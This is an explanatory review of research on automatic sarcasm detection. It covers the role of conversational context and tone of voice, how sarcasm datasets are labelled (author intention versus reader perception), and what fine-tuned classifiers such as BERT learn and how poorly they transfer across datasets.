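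The results do not show a clear benefit from reading the conversation. One team fine-tuned BERT on the reply alone and scored 0.679 on Reddit, ahead of five teams whose systems also read earlier messages. One of those five also used BERT, joined the earlier messages to the reply, and scored 0.603. On Twitter the same two teams scored about the same, at 0.722 and 0.719. The second-place systems, which scored 0.750 on Reddit and 0.791 on Twitter, did read the conversation, but they also used a stronger pretrained model. The winner scored 0.834 on Reddit and 0.931 on Twitter, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute its lead to a method of making extra training examples from unlabelled conversations. The winning team found almost no further gain from reading more than three earlier messages.

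The teams differed in their models and training as well as in the context they used, so their rankings can't isolate the effect of context. One plausible reason the conversation helped so little is that most teams attached it to the reply as one long string, so the model had to learn from a few thousand examples which words were the remark and which were the background. One team compared several forms of input and did best when it put a marker between the conversation and the reply. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that long threads were too rare in the data for models to learn from them, and report that using more than three messages could lower the score.

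### Knowing the speaker and the subject

The three best systems in that competition all failed on the same 80 Reddit replies and 20 tweets. Ghosh and colleagues found no connection between these failures and the length of the conversation. The replies were about subjects like baseball teams, internet bills and vaccination, and the organisers guess that the training data had not prepared the systems for them. A reader who knows that a baseball team loses every week can understand sarcastic praise for it without the earlier messages, which might not help a reader who doesn't know this.

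Knowledge of the speaker matters in the same way. Wallace and colleagues describe a comment that begins "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and says that the talkathon made the Republicans look sane. All three annotators asked for context. The comment was in a forum for conservatives, and Ted Cruz is a conservative senator, so the forum alone suggested praise. But the commenter's earlier posts repeatedly ridiculed Cruz, and all three annotators decided that this one was ironic. Wallace and colleagues also imagine a reviewer who usually reads Dostoevsky and writes a glowing review of *Twilight*, a vampire romance for teenagers. The reviewer is probably being ironic, but many people enjoy *Twilight*, so knowing the reviewer's habits would still leave a few errors, as with the meeting-haters who for once were pleased.

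Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, tested whether readers recognize sarcasm better when they can look up the writer. Thirty British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, each supplied one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted, so the labels on the 240 tweets record what the writers intended. In one version of the experiment, readers saw only the text of each tweet. In the other, the researchers gave them a link and invited them to look at the surrounding tweets and the writer's profile. Readers seem to have done so, since they took about seven minutes longer in that version.

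The link made very little difference to F1 when readers had the same sex, country and age group as the author. For the British women's tweets, F1 was 0.640 both with the text alone and with the link. With the link, readers found more of the sarcastic tweets, so recall rose from 0.633 to 0.722, but they also labelled more sincere tweets as sarcastic, and precision fell from 0.648 to 0.575. For the American men's tweets, F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.498.

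Even being friends with the writer may not help readers much. Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger of Chatham University had people judge the emotional tone of e-mails from friends and from strangers, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, the judges did badly with both. The studies covered emotions in general, not just sarcasm. One possible reason for the result is that readers need a specific fact about the writer, as in the meeting example, where the judge knows the writer's opinion of meetings. A friend knows many facts about the writer, and a stranger who looks at a profile page learns a few, but either may not know the one needed to interpret a particular message.

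### Tone of voice and face

Speakers can also mark sarcasm by how they talk, which is lost in written text. Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues measured this loss in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). In one of their experiments, 30 pairs of university students had to communicate a list of statements, half of them sarcastic and half serious, some by e-mail and some by recorded voice. According to Vickers, who described the experiment for the American Management Association, people who heard the recordings correctly recognised a statement as sarcastic or serious 73% of the time. People who read the e-mails were right 56% of the time, which the researchers considered no better than guessing. Even with the voice, listeners misjudged more than a quarter of the statements.

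The senders had expected to do much better by e-mail than they did. The researchers think this happened because people who write a sarcastic sentence "hear" it in the tone they intend and find it hard to imagine reading it without that tone. If so, writers will often leave out the cues a reader needs, because the sentence already sounds sarcastic to them.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, a study from the University of Groningen, tests whether models gain as much from sound as the students did. It uses clips from English-language television comedies and from Chinese stand-up comedy. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts text, sound and images, different parts of the same clips without any training on the task. The figures are macro-F1 in per cent.

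| What the model received | English television | Chinese stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| Sound | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Still frames from the video | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Transcript and sound | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| All three | 62.2 | 56.3 |

Each addition to the transcript helped on the English clips, but nothing beat the transcript alone on the Chinese clips. Adding sound to the Chinese transcripts made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic" but no better at telling sarcastic remarks from sincere ones. It caught 34 sarcastic remarks it had missed and wrongly flagged 43 sincere ones it had previously got right, and none of its other answers changed. On the 181 English test clips, sound corrected 24 errors and introduced 13. After correction for the number of comparisons, the change in total errors was not statistically significant in either language, but the shift from misses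 to false alarms on the Chinese clips was.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, found a likely reason. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on Mandarin and English. The errors clustered on speech with raised pitch and irregular pauses, which fits a stereotype of expressive talk but is not how speakers of either language mark sarcasm. To check that these features caused the errors, the researchers altered only the pitch and the pauses, and the models then labelled up to 60% of sincere remarks sarcastic. Both this study and the Groningen study found false alarms, but Chen and colleagues report that sound did not help the models catch more sarcasm, whereas the Groningen researchers found that it did.

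Still images alone did little to help classifiers detect sarcasm. But they are a poor test of whether facial expressions reveal it, because a few frames from a clip do not show a smirk forming or eyes rolling.

Training on labelled examples makes sound more useful, though the gain is still modest. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one type of classifier on the English television clips. F1 was 69.1% with the transcript, 67.5% with the sound and 70.8% with both. When they repeated this on 11,024 utterances from an American podcast, the figures were 72.5%, 61.6% and 73.6%, in the same order. Adding sound to the transcript therefore raised F1 by one or two points.

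The podcast figures probably understate how much tone can help. Two language models, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, labelled the utterances from transcripts, and people trained in phonetics reviewed only the 2,884 on which the models disagreed. The training labels for the other three-quarters were based on text alone, so a remark that was sarcastic only in its tone would usually be labelled sincere. In the television clips, by contrast, people sometimes chose a label because of an actor's facial expression, which a classifier that uses only the transcript and the sound cannot detect.

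The students' gain of 17 points cannot be compared with the classifiers' gain of one or two, because the material was different. Comedy writers put much of the sarcasm into the lines themselves, so a comedy transcript contains more signs of it than the students' e-mails did.

### Readers from other backgrounds

How much a text leaves out also depends on who reads it. Oprea and Magdy had several groups of readers label the same tweets. One group matched the tweets' writers in sex, country and age, another differed in all three, and each of the others differed in only one. Each group gave three labels per tweet. These are the F1 scores.

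| Readers, compared with the author | British women's tweets, text only | British women's tweets, with link | American men's tweets, text only | American men's tweets, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same background | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.498 |
| Different sex, country and age | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.404 | 0.498 |
| Over 45 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Other sex | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.548 | 0.552 |
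| Other country | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.476 | 0.502 |
| Fluent, but not native speakers | 0.549 | 0.591 | 0.430 | 0.506 |

With the text alone, the young British women were significantly better at reading each other's sarcasm than older British women, older American men or non-native speakers. Nearly all of the difference was in precision. The older and non-native readers found about as many of the sarcastic tweets but saw sarcasm in more of the sincere ones. The link to the author's page helped the readers least like the author most, and with it only the age gap in F1 remained significant. That fits the idea of common ground, since readers who resemble the author already know much of what the page could tell them.

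The American men's tweets fit less well with the idea that a shared background helps readers recognize sarcasm. Young American women caught 63% of the men's sarcasm, while other young American men caught 51%. None of the differences in F1 for these tweets was statistically significant. The older British women's F1 of 0.404 is about what a reader would get by calling every tweet sarcastic, since a quarter of them were. All these scores are based on only 30 sarcastic tweets from each group of authors. Oprea and Magdy's abstract lists country among the significant influences, but in their results changing only the reader's country never made a significant difference.

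In *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm*, Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues (2024) tested 39 volunteers with a weaker grasp of English. Most were Japanese, and only a third rated their own English as fluent. Together they judged 300 of the Reddit comments from the 2020 competition, half of them sarcastic. They were right 53% of the time, and recognised 43% of the sarcastic comments when they couldn't see the conversation and 45% when they could.

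These readers missed sarcasm, whereas Oprea and Magdy's non-native readers saw too much of it. The instructions may explain part of this, because Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues told people to choose "not sarcastic" when unsure. The comparison with and without context is also weak. Each condition used different comments, and the people and all three models did slightly worse on the comments that came with context, averaged over sarcastic and sincere ones, perhaps because those comments were harder. With no native speakers in the study, it is hard to tell how much of the low score was due to language.

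The volunteers tended to wrongly see sarcasm in comments about politics and to miss it in comments about everyday matters such as IKEA furniture. Questions also gave them trouble. Of the 26 comments that every reader got wrong, ten contained a question, compared with four of the 41 that every reader got right. Each comment had only about four readers, since each volunteer saw only 30 comments.

Fluent speakers can still misunderstand local expressions. Aditya Joshi, a computer scientist in Sydney, had studied English for more than 20 years before he moved to Australia. When a colleague there greeted him with "How are you going?", he answered, "I am taking a bus." *‘Are you joking, mate?’* (Joshi, 2025) compares this misunderstanding with the trouble that language models have with varieties of English they have seen less of. To measure that trouble, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built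 *BESSTIE*, a benchmark of Australian, Indian and British texts labelled for sentiment and sarcasm.

According to Song and colleagues, models lose accuracy when they go from "inner-circle" English, which most people in countries such as Britain and Australia speak as a first language, to "outer-circle" English, an established second language in countries such as India. The loss is especially large for sarcasm. Missing knowledge of local people, places and manners would explain why sarcasm suffers more than sentiment, because a reader can often tell that a review is unhappy without that knowledge. But the texts in one variety may also be harder than those in another, or the annotators stricter, and we cannot distinguish these causes from unfamiliarity by a lower score alone. The benchmark also has no American texts, so it cannot by itself support the headline of Joshi's article, that AI fails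 to get sarcasm in "non-American varieties of English".

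## What the labels record: the author's intention or a reader's impression

A speaker and a listener can disagree about whether a remark was sarcastic. If someone says "Lovely weather" sarcastically in a room with the curtains closed, for example, the listener may take it literally. People who build a sarcasm dataset have to decide whose answer to use as the label. Researchers call a text intended sarcasm if its author says it is sarcastic, and perceived sarcasm if a reader judges it to be. Of the four common sources of labels, tags that authors add to their posts and authors' later reports about their own texts record intention. Outside annotators record perception, and later remarks in the same conversation can record either.

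### Tags that authors add

Some Twitter users mark sarcasm with "#sarcasm", and some Reddit users mark it with "/s". Searching for these marks gives researchers labels from the writers themselves with little effort. The largest collection of this kind is SARC, the 533 million Reddit comments from which Gole and Miranskyy drew their data. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, who describe how they built it in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017), kept only comments by people who had used "/s" in the same month or earlier, because a missing tag means little if the writer doesn't know the convention. They also dropped replies to sarcastic comments, since people often answer sarcasm with more sarcasm and don't mark it.

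The typical error with tags is that untagged sarcasm counts as sincere. Authors leave the tag out when they think the sarcasm is obvious, for instance to somebody they argue with regularly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are sarcastic, but only 50 carry the tag. A perfect detector flags all 100. The labels turn 50 of these into false alarms, so the detector has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%:

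F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

A second detector flags only the 50 tagged posts and misses the other 50 sarcastic posts. Its F1 measured against the tags is 1, so a team that trusted the scores would choose the worse detector. In general, if authors tag a share t of their sarcastic posts and never tag a sincere one, a perfect detector gets an F1 of 2t / (1 + t).

Khodak and his co-authors checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand, with the conversation in view. About 1% of the tagged comments were not sarcastic, and about 2% of the untagged ones were. That 2% is eight times the share of comments that carry a tag. If these rates are accurate, commenters tagged about one sarcastic comment in nine, and a perfect detector scored against the tags would get an F1 of about 0.2 on the whole collection. This is a rough estimate, because 2% of 500 is only ten comments. It also measures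 perceived sarcasm, because it depends on whether a comment looked sarcastic to the people checking.

On a test set with equal numbers of tagged and untagged comments, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.985 at the same label error rates. Balancing the data therefore removes most of this problem, though probably less than that figure suggests. The balanced version of SARC pairs a tagged reply with an untagged reply to the same comment, and Khodak and colleagues note that a comment that draws one sarcastic reply often draws others, so these untagged replies may be sarcastic more often than untagged comments in general.

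Many of the comments also depend on a picture or an article that the label does not record. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, includes a sarcasm task made from SARC. To get comments that mostly make sense on their own, it keeps only those with at least 100 characters and a reply, which are 679 of the 64,666 examples in the balanced test set.

### Outside annotators

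Sarcasm Corpus V2, published in 2016, has 9,386 posts from three online debate sites, half of them sarcastic. Nine people judged each post after reading the one before it. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, report that the annotators agreed 80% of the time on one part of the collection. Agreement was far lower on the television scenes described earlier, a dataset called MUStARD. Two people judged each scene, and for most scenes their agreement was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

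κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who guess at random on a balanced set agree half the time, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Labels typically go wrong here because the annotator does not know what the author meant. A 2013 dataset by Ellen Riloff and others shows how far an annotator's judgment can diverge from the author's intention. They collected 1,600 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag and 1,600 without, deleted the hashtags, and asked people to judge the texts. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) retrieved 1,832 of these tweets. Of the 831 retrieved tweets that had carried the hashtag, annotators had labelled 486, or 58%, as not sarcastic.

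Oprea and Magdy take this as evidence that annotators miss what authors intend. It is also evidence against using the tags as labels. An author who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is discussing sarcasm, but the search counts the tweet as sarcastic. Other authors may have relied on the hashtag to signal that a plain sentence was sarcastic, so readers who saw the sentence without it had no way to tell.

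### Later remarks in the conversation

People often explain sarcasm after somebody has misunderstood it. *Reactive Supervision* (Shmueli, Ku and Ray, 2020) used these explanations to find sarcastic tweets automatically. A program searched Twitter for the phrase "being sarcastic" and used the pronoun to identify whose tweet it referred to. "I was just being sarcastic!" points to an earlier tweet by the same person, and the program accepted it only if the thread contained exactly one such tweet. "Why are you being sarcastic?" points to the person the writer is answering, and "She was just being sarcastic!" to somebody else in the thread. The first form labels intended sarcasm, and the other two label perceived sarcasm.

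In 48 days the program found 65,000 such remarks and discarded 77% of them, mostly because it could not identify whom they were about. The resulting dataset, SPIRS, has 10,300 tweets of intended sarcasm and 4,700 of perceived sarcasm. The researchers checked 200 tweets for each form of remark and found at least 97% of the labels correct.

The labels are accurate, but the sample is unusual, because people don't need to write "I was being sarcastic" when everyone got the joke. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, warn that the method may favour confusing examples. The dataset's counts support this. For 9,065 of the 10,300 tweets of intended sarcasm, the program also found a reply from someone who seemed to have missed it. The 15,000 sincere examples are random tweets without sarcasm-related words, so an unknown number are sarcastic. A tweet counts as perceived sarcasm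 if a single reader said so, whatever other readers thought. *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* extends the method to about 35,000 labelled tweets and adds other tweets by the same users as context.

### Authors who label their own texts

The most direct way to find out what authors meant is to ask them. For the iSarcasm dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for their own old tweets, as they had in their study of readers' backgrounds. The users also had to explain why their sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely, which made it harder to submit one carelessly. The dataset has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets. None has a sarcasm hashtag, so a hashtag search would have missed all the sarcastic ones.

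Authors use the word "sarcasm" loosely, and they choose which of their tweets to submit. A linguist sorted the 777 tweets and found that only 324 fitted a narrow definition of sarcasm, a remark that contradicts the facts and criticises somebody. Another 245 were ironic without an obvious target, and the rest were satire, overstatements, understatements or rhetorical questions. One tweet classified as an overstatement called meeting old classmates at a vape shop the worst part of giving up cigarettes.

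Readers' judgments also enter the dataset through quality control. The users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets, and the researchers removed 459, partly because the linguist found some of the explanations unclear or unjustified. A tweet labeled sarcastic in iSarcasm is therefore one that its author called sarcastic and that a reader with the author's explanation found plausibly sarcastic.

Abu Farha and colleagues extended the approach to Arabic for iSarcasmEval, a 2022 competition. The English training set has 867 sarcastic and 2,601 sincere texts, plus a sincere version of each sarcastic one. The Arabic training set has 745 sarcastic texts out of 3,103. Asking Arabic speakers for old tweets had produced poor data, so the organisers asked them to write short sarcastic texts instead. They found that many of these were not really sarcastic and hired native speakers of each dialect to check them.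 They used a similar method for both test sets because the recruitment platform had restricted the collection of participants' own tweets. People who write sarcasm for a stranger on request may make it more obvious than they would among friends.

### Sarcasm that does not come across

Oprea and Magdy also measured how often readers correctly identify an author's intention. Three people of the same gender and from the same country labelled each tweet in the iSarcasm test set, and the majority vote set the label.

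| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere, which gives an F1 of 0.616. They also disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

Even a careful reader can miss sarcasm that refers to an event they don't know about. In one sarcastic tweet, a fan thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and adds that they made their flight. According to the explanation, the writer had berated the fan in front of the audience for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch. Unlike a stranger, the writer could probably recognize the sarcasm, so the experiment may overstate how often sarcasm fails with the people it is meant for.

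Programs did much worse than the readers. A neural network that scored an F1 of 0.741 on the Riloff tweets scored 0.342 on iSarcasm, slightly above the 0.32 it would get by calling every tweet in the test set sarcastic. About a fifth of the tweets in each set are sarcastic, so the mix of texts doesn't explain the difference in score. The network dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current models, so the result is better evidence about the labels than about what machines can do today.

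Differences between datasets could still explain part of the drop, since the tweets were not the same. Jang and Frassinelli avoided this problem by collecting both kinds of label for the same texts. In their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, participants read short scenes about an acquaintance called Steve, typed what they would say to him, and then rated their own replies from 1 ("not at all" sarcastic) to 6 ("completely"). In one scene, Steve smiles strangely and gives the participant, who owns no plants, a watering can. Four to six observers then rated each reply. If a rating of 4 or more counts as sarcastic, participants called 2,210 of about 7,000 replies sarcastic and observers called 2,398.

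The researchers fine-tuned three models on each set of labels, using balanced data. These are the F1 scores when the models read both the scene and the reply.

| Model | Authors' labels | Observers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Every model predicted observers' labels better than authors' labels, by four or five points, or by three or four when it read only the reply. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a language model resembles an observer because it has only outward signs and no access to the speaker's motives. Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. An author's label is one person's rating, while an observers' label combines several people's ratings, which evens out individual quirks and makes the label easier to predict. Comparing authors' labels with those of a single observer would help separate the two explanations.

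### Datasets that keep the disagreement

A majority vote gives a text the same label whether five readers split three to two or all agree. Some researchers now publish every annotator's answer instead. *EPIC*, by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, collected 3,000 pairs of a post and a reply from Reddit and Twitter, in the English of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four people from those countries judged whether the replies were ironic, with about five people judging each reply. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 2,010 replies, about two-thirds.

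They also argue that a majority vote represents some groups better than others. Annotators who identified as white had an average kappa of 0.493 with the majority label, against 0.414 for those who identified as Asian. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many groups and had only 18 Asian annotators. The gap between Indian and Irish annotators was slightly larger (0.413 against 0.500) but fell just short of significance. There is strong evidence that majority votes hide disagreement, but these results are weaker evidence of whose views they hide.

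MultiPICo applies the same design to nine languages, with 18,778 pairs and 506 annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement that included both MultiPICo and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. Teams could predict the distribution of readers' answers or each annotator's answer. In one scene from the sarcasm corpus, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four observers rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the correct distribution is 50% for a rating of 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

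For MultiPICo, the organisers scored each prediction by adding its errors on "ironic" and "not ironic", so a program that predicts 80% "ironic" when 60% of readers chose that label has a total error of 0.4. The best system averaged 0.422, so it misestimated the share of readers who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average. Predicting the most common distribution for every reply was off by about 26 points. Some of the remaining error is due to small samples. Even a program that correctly predicted that half of all readers would see irony in a reply would miss the share among five random readers by 19 points on average.

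For the sarcasm corpus, the organisers measured how far, on average, a system's predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The distance was 0.75 points for the best system and 1.17 for predicting the most common distribution.

Individual readers were harder to predict on MultiPICo. The best system mispredicted 28.9% of annotators' answers, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Only the winning team did significantly better than that baseline. Its model was given examples of each annotator's earlier judgments, which helped a great deal, while adding the annotators' demographics helped almost not at all. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the answers of someone it has never seen.

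*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses the same data outside a competition. It treats each text-annotator pair as a separate example and samples 1,000 pairs from each of the two collections.

### Which label is the right one

In all the main theories of sarcasm, a remark is sarcastic because of what the speaker is doing with it, so a reader can be wrong. The listener behind the curtains misreads the remark about the weather because they lack a fact, not because they have a different perspective. Oprea and Magdy conclude that nobody should trust outside annotators to label sarcasm, and that opinion mining programs need to identify what the author meant. For example, a company that counts complaints wants to know whether the customer was complaining, even if five strangers thought the review was friendly.

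One argument for labeling sarcasm by readers' impressions is that a text can have several reasonable interpretations. Leonardelli and colleagues call the assumption of a single correct reading a convenient idealization. For some purposes, the reader's impression also matters more than the author's intention. Oprea and Magdy accept that a program for detecting hate speech should consider how different audiences might take a post, and Shmueli and colleagues suggest warning people about texts that even one reader might wrongly take as sarcastic.

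Each kind of label has a weakness that its supporters tend to play down. An author's label can be true and still impossible to recover from the text, as with the book signing. Such labels lower the highest score any judge can reach, so a low score on them does not show that a model understands language badly. A distribution of readers' answers depends on whom the researchers recruited, and it mixes real differences of interpretation with carelessness. To separate the two, annotators for another dataset in the 2025 competition, on whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels and then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. EPIC used attention checks, which catch people who don't read the text but miss people who misread it.

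The choice of label can change which model looks good. Suppose an author meant a post sarcastically and two of five readers noticed. A model that puts the probability of sarcasm at 40% matches the share of readers who noticed. With the usual cut-off of 50%, it classifies the post as not sarcastic, which agrees with the readers' majority vote but is wrong about the author's intention. A researcher with only the author's label would count this as a model error and couldn't see that most readers made the same mistake.

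## What fine-tuned classifiers learn from sarcasm data

Whichever kind of label a dataset uses, fine-tuning gives a classifier only a text and a yes-or-no answer for each example. Anything the classifier learns about sarcasm has to come from those pairs or from pretraining.

### From words to a probability

A fine-tuned classifier labels a remark such as "I love sitting in traffic" in six steps:

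1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and puts an extra marker at the front that stands for no word.
2. It looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard version of BERT. At this step, "love" has the same vector in every text.
3. The network's layers recalculate each vector as a weighted mix that draws on the other tokens, so "love" ends up with a different vector next to "traffic" than next to "song". DistilBERT, the small version of BERT that *Small Wins Big* tested, has six such layers.
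4. The program keeps one vector for the whole text. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, used the vector of the marker at the front, which by then has drawn on all the other tokens.
5. A linear layer weighs the numbers in that vector and turns them into a probability. This is the logistic regression described earlier, except that the network has produced the features itself.
6. If the probability is above 0.5, the program answers "sarcastic".

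Fine-tuning adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that shows how far the probability was from the label:

loss = −ln P(sarcastic) if the label is "sarcastic"

loss = −ln (1 − P(sarcastic)) if the label is "sincere"

If the classifier gives the remark about traffic a 0.62 probability of being sarcastic, the loss is 0.48 when the label is "sarcastic" and 0.97 when it is "sincere". An algorithm then slightly changes the parameters of the linear layer and the layers of step 3 to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of texts.

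According to Grice, a listener recognises sarcasm by working out that the speaker believes the remark is false and expects the listener to see that. A classifier that worked this way would need some equivalent of that inference by step 4, because the linear layer can only weigh numbers already in the vector. The vectors in step 2 cannot contain it because they are the same whether the writer is sincere or sarcastic. The layers in step 3 would have to build it from the combination of words and what the network learned in pretraining about the world and people.

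The training loss does not directly reward a classifier for representing what the writer expects readers to know. The loss depends only on the predicted probability and the label, so a classifier with this representation has the same loss as one that reacts to "love" a few words before "traffic", provided they give the same probabilities. Training could still produce the representation indirectly if a dataset had many texts that no simpler feature could classify correctly. For example, the dataset could describe the scene for each "Lovely weather" and include the office worker's mistake and the phone caller's lie, both labelled "sincere", alongside the walker's sarcasm. None of the datasets described so far deliberately includes lies and mistakes like these.

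### Praise for something unpleasant

The contrast between a positive sentiment and a negative situation is a simple feature that works well enough to have shaped the field. Ellen Riloff and colleagues, whose hashtag tweets were among the early datasets, named it in the title of their 2013 paper, *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*. Jang and Frassinelli list it among the working definitions researchers have used to detect sarcasm automatically.

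Fine-tuned classifiers catch remarks like "Great! I love waking up sick", an example from *Deep and Dense Sarcasm Detection* (2019). A program that counts positive and negative words is likely to call it positive because of "Great" and "love". A person sees the sarcasm because nearly everyone dislikes waking up sick. A fine-tuned classifier can also use the clash between "love" and "sick", because it lets the vectors for the two words affect each other. This cue requires no information about the writer, and it suits the most common kind of sarcasm, which praises something that has gone wrong.

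A classifier that looks for praise of something unpleasant misses sarcasm that contains no praise. In a scene about a watering can from the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, one participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The reply contains no praise and mentions nothing unpleasant. The joke depends on the participant having no plants, which only the scene description reveals. The cue also produces false alarms, because people sometimes enjoy things that sound unpleasant. A new parent may sincerely write, "I loved being up with her at 4 a.m."

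If sarcasm were mostly a matter of sentiment, training on sentiment might help a classifier detect it. *Small Wins Big* tried this with DistilBERT, training it first on sarcastic and sincere English headlines, then on 1,935 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and testing it on headlines in mixed Hindi and English. Its accuracy was 56.9% without the tweets, 53.9% with English tweets, and 58.9% with tweets in the mixed language. This is only weak evidence against sentiment as a cue, because a label for a whole tweet does not mark a clash of sentiment within it, and tweets are not much like headlines.

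### Facts too obvious to write down

Pretraining may be least able to supply the common sense that this cue lacks where sarcasm needs it most. People seldom write down what everyone already knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. For example, someone who learned about sheep only from books might overestimate how many are black, because writers rarely mention that a sheep is white. Sarcasm depends on facts that are obvious to both speaker and listener. If people also leave those facts out of their writing, a model that learned from it will have gaps in the shared knowledge that sarcastic speakers rely on.

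This is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured it directly. The review *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022) supports parts of the argument. It cites work linking the likelihood of sarcasm to how much the speaker and audience have in common. It also cites an argument by Misra and colleagues that a model without common sense would learn only the words that happen to distinguish the two classes. The argument also fits an error in *Small Wins Big*, where the best classifier missed the sarcasm in a translation of the headline "Bush elected president of Iraq". Recognizing that sarcasm depends on knowing that George W. Bush was never president of Iraq, which people rarely need to write down.

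Other evidence points against the hypothesis. People complain about illness, traffic and meetings all the time, so the facts behind much everyday sarcasm are well represented in writing. Sarcastic writers also state obvious facts in reverse, as when they claim to love being ill. In experiments on three sarcasm datasets, a classifier given common-sense knowledge from a separate collection of facts did no better than one without it. The collection may have had the same gaps, or the pretrained model may already have learned most of what was in it.

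Many failures also depend on facts that are not obvious to everyone. The competition systems that misread replies about baseball teams lacked information that sports pages print every day, and only an acquaintance would know how a particular colleague feels about meetings. Reporting bias explains neither case. The classifier that missed the Bush headline also missed "Child's favorite restaurant also dad's favorite bar", which could be true.

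A direct test would compare sarcastic remarks that rely on facts people often write down with remarks that rely on facts people rarely write down, after checking that human readers find both kinds equally easy. If the hypothesis is right, models should do worse on the second kind, and the difference should remain as models get larger, though larger models can often infer unstated facts from stated ones, which would shrink it.

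### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A classifier that has learned to recognise sarcasm in general should recognise it in texts from a new source. Jang and Frassinelli tested this with four datasets: their own corpus of replies to Steve, the television scenes in MUStARD, the debate posts in Sarcasm Corpus V2, and the tweets in iSarcasmEval. They balanced each dataset so that half the texts were sarcastic, fine-tuned a model on 64% of it, and kept 20% for the final test. The table gives BERT's average F-scores when its input was only the remark, using the observers' labels for the replies to Steve.

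| Trained on | Tested on replies to Steve | Tested on television | Tested on debate posts | Tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to Steve | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Television | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate posts | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Tweets | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Seven of the twelve scores on unfamiliar datasets are below 0.50, the score a coin flip would get on a balanced test set. A classifier can score that low and still be right at least half the time if it gives most texts the same label. The model trained on debate posts had the best score on its own kind of text and the lowest or joint lowest on every other kind, so a high score within one dataset did not predict how well a classifier would transfer.

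Some of the failures of the other two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are weak evidence about transfer. They scored between 0.41 and 0.44 on television scenes and tweets even after training on them, so they had learned little that could transfer. The training was very short. Two passes through 64% of the 690 television scenes, in batches of 64, update a model only about 14 times. The debate posts are a better test because RoBERTa learned them well. It scored 0.80 on them, but between 0.49 and 0.54 on the other three datasets when it read only the remarks.

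Jang and Frassinelli also looked at the words that helped BERT recognise sarcasm. For each dataset, they compared the words in sarcastic texts that only the model trained on that dataset had recognised with those in sarcastic texts that only models trained on other datasets had recognised. In the debate posts, the first group contained more angry words, swearing and online slang. In the television data, it contained more words about family and achievement, which the researchers link to the characters' conversations in *The Big Bang Theory*. In the replies to Steve, it contained more words of agreement, and more religious words because of phrases like "oh my god".

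Jang and Frassinelli conclude that sarcasm itself varies. People arguing about gun control with strangers use it to wound, while people writing about their own lives on Twitter often aim it at themselves, as in a tweet about a laptop's control button falling off, "How symbolic for my life." The vocabulary results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler idea that each model learned how people in one place talk. An angry word may be a sign of sarcasm in a debate forum but not among friends. BERT averaged 0.71 when trained on all four datasets together, which is lower than it scored on the debate posts or on the replies with their scenes when trained on each alone.

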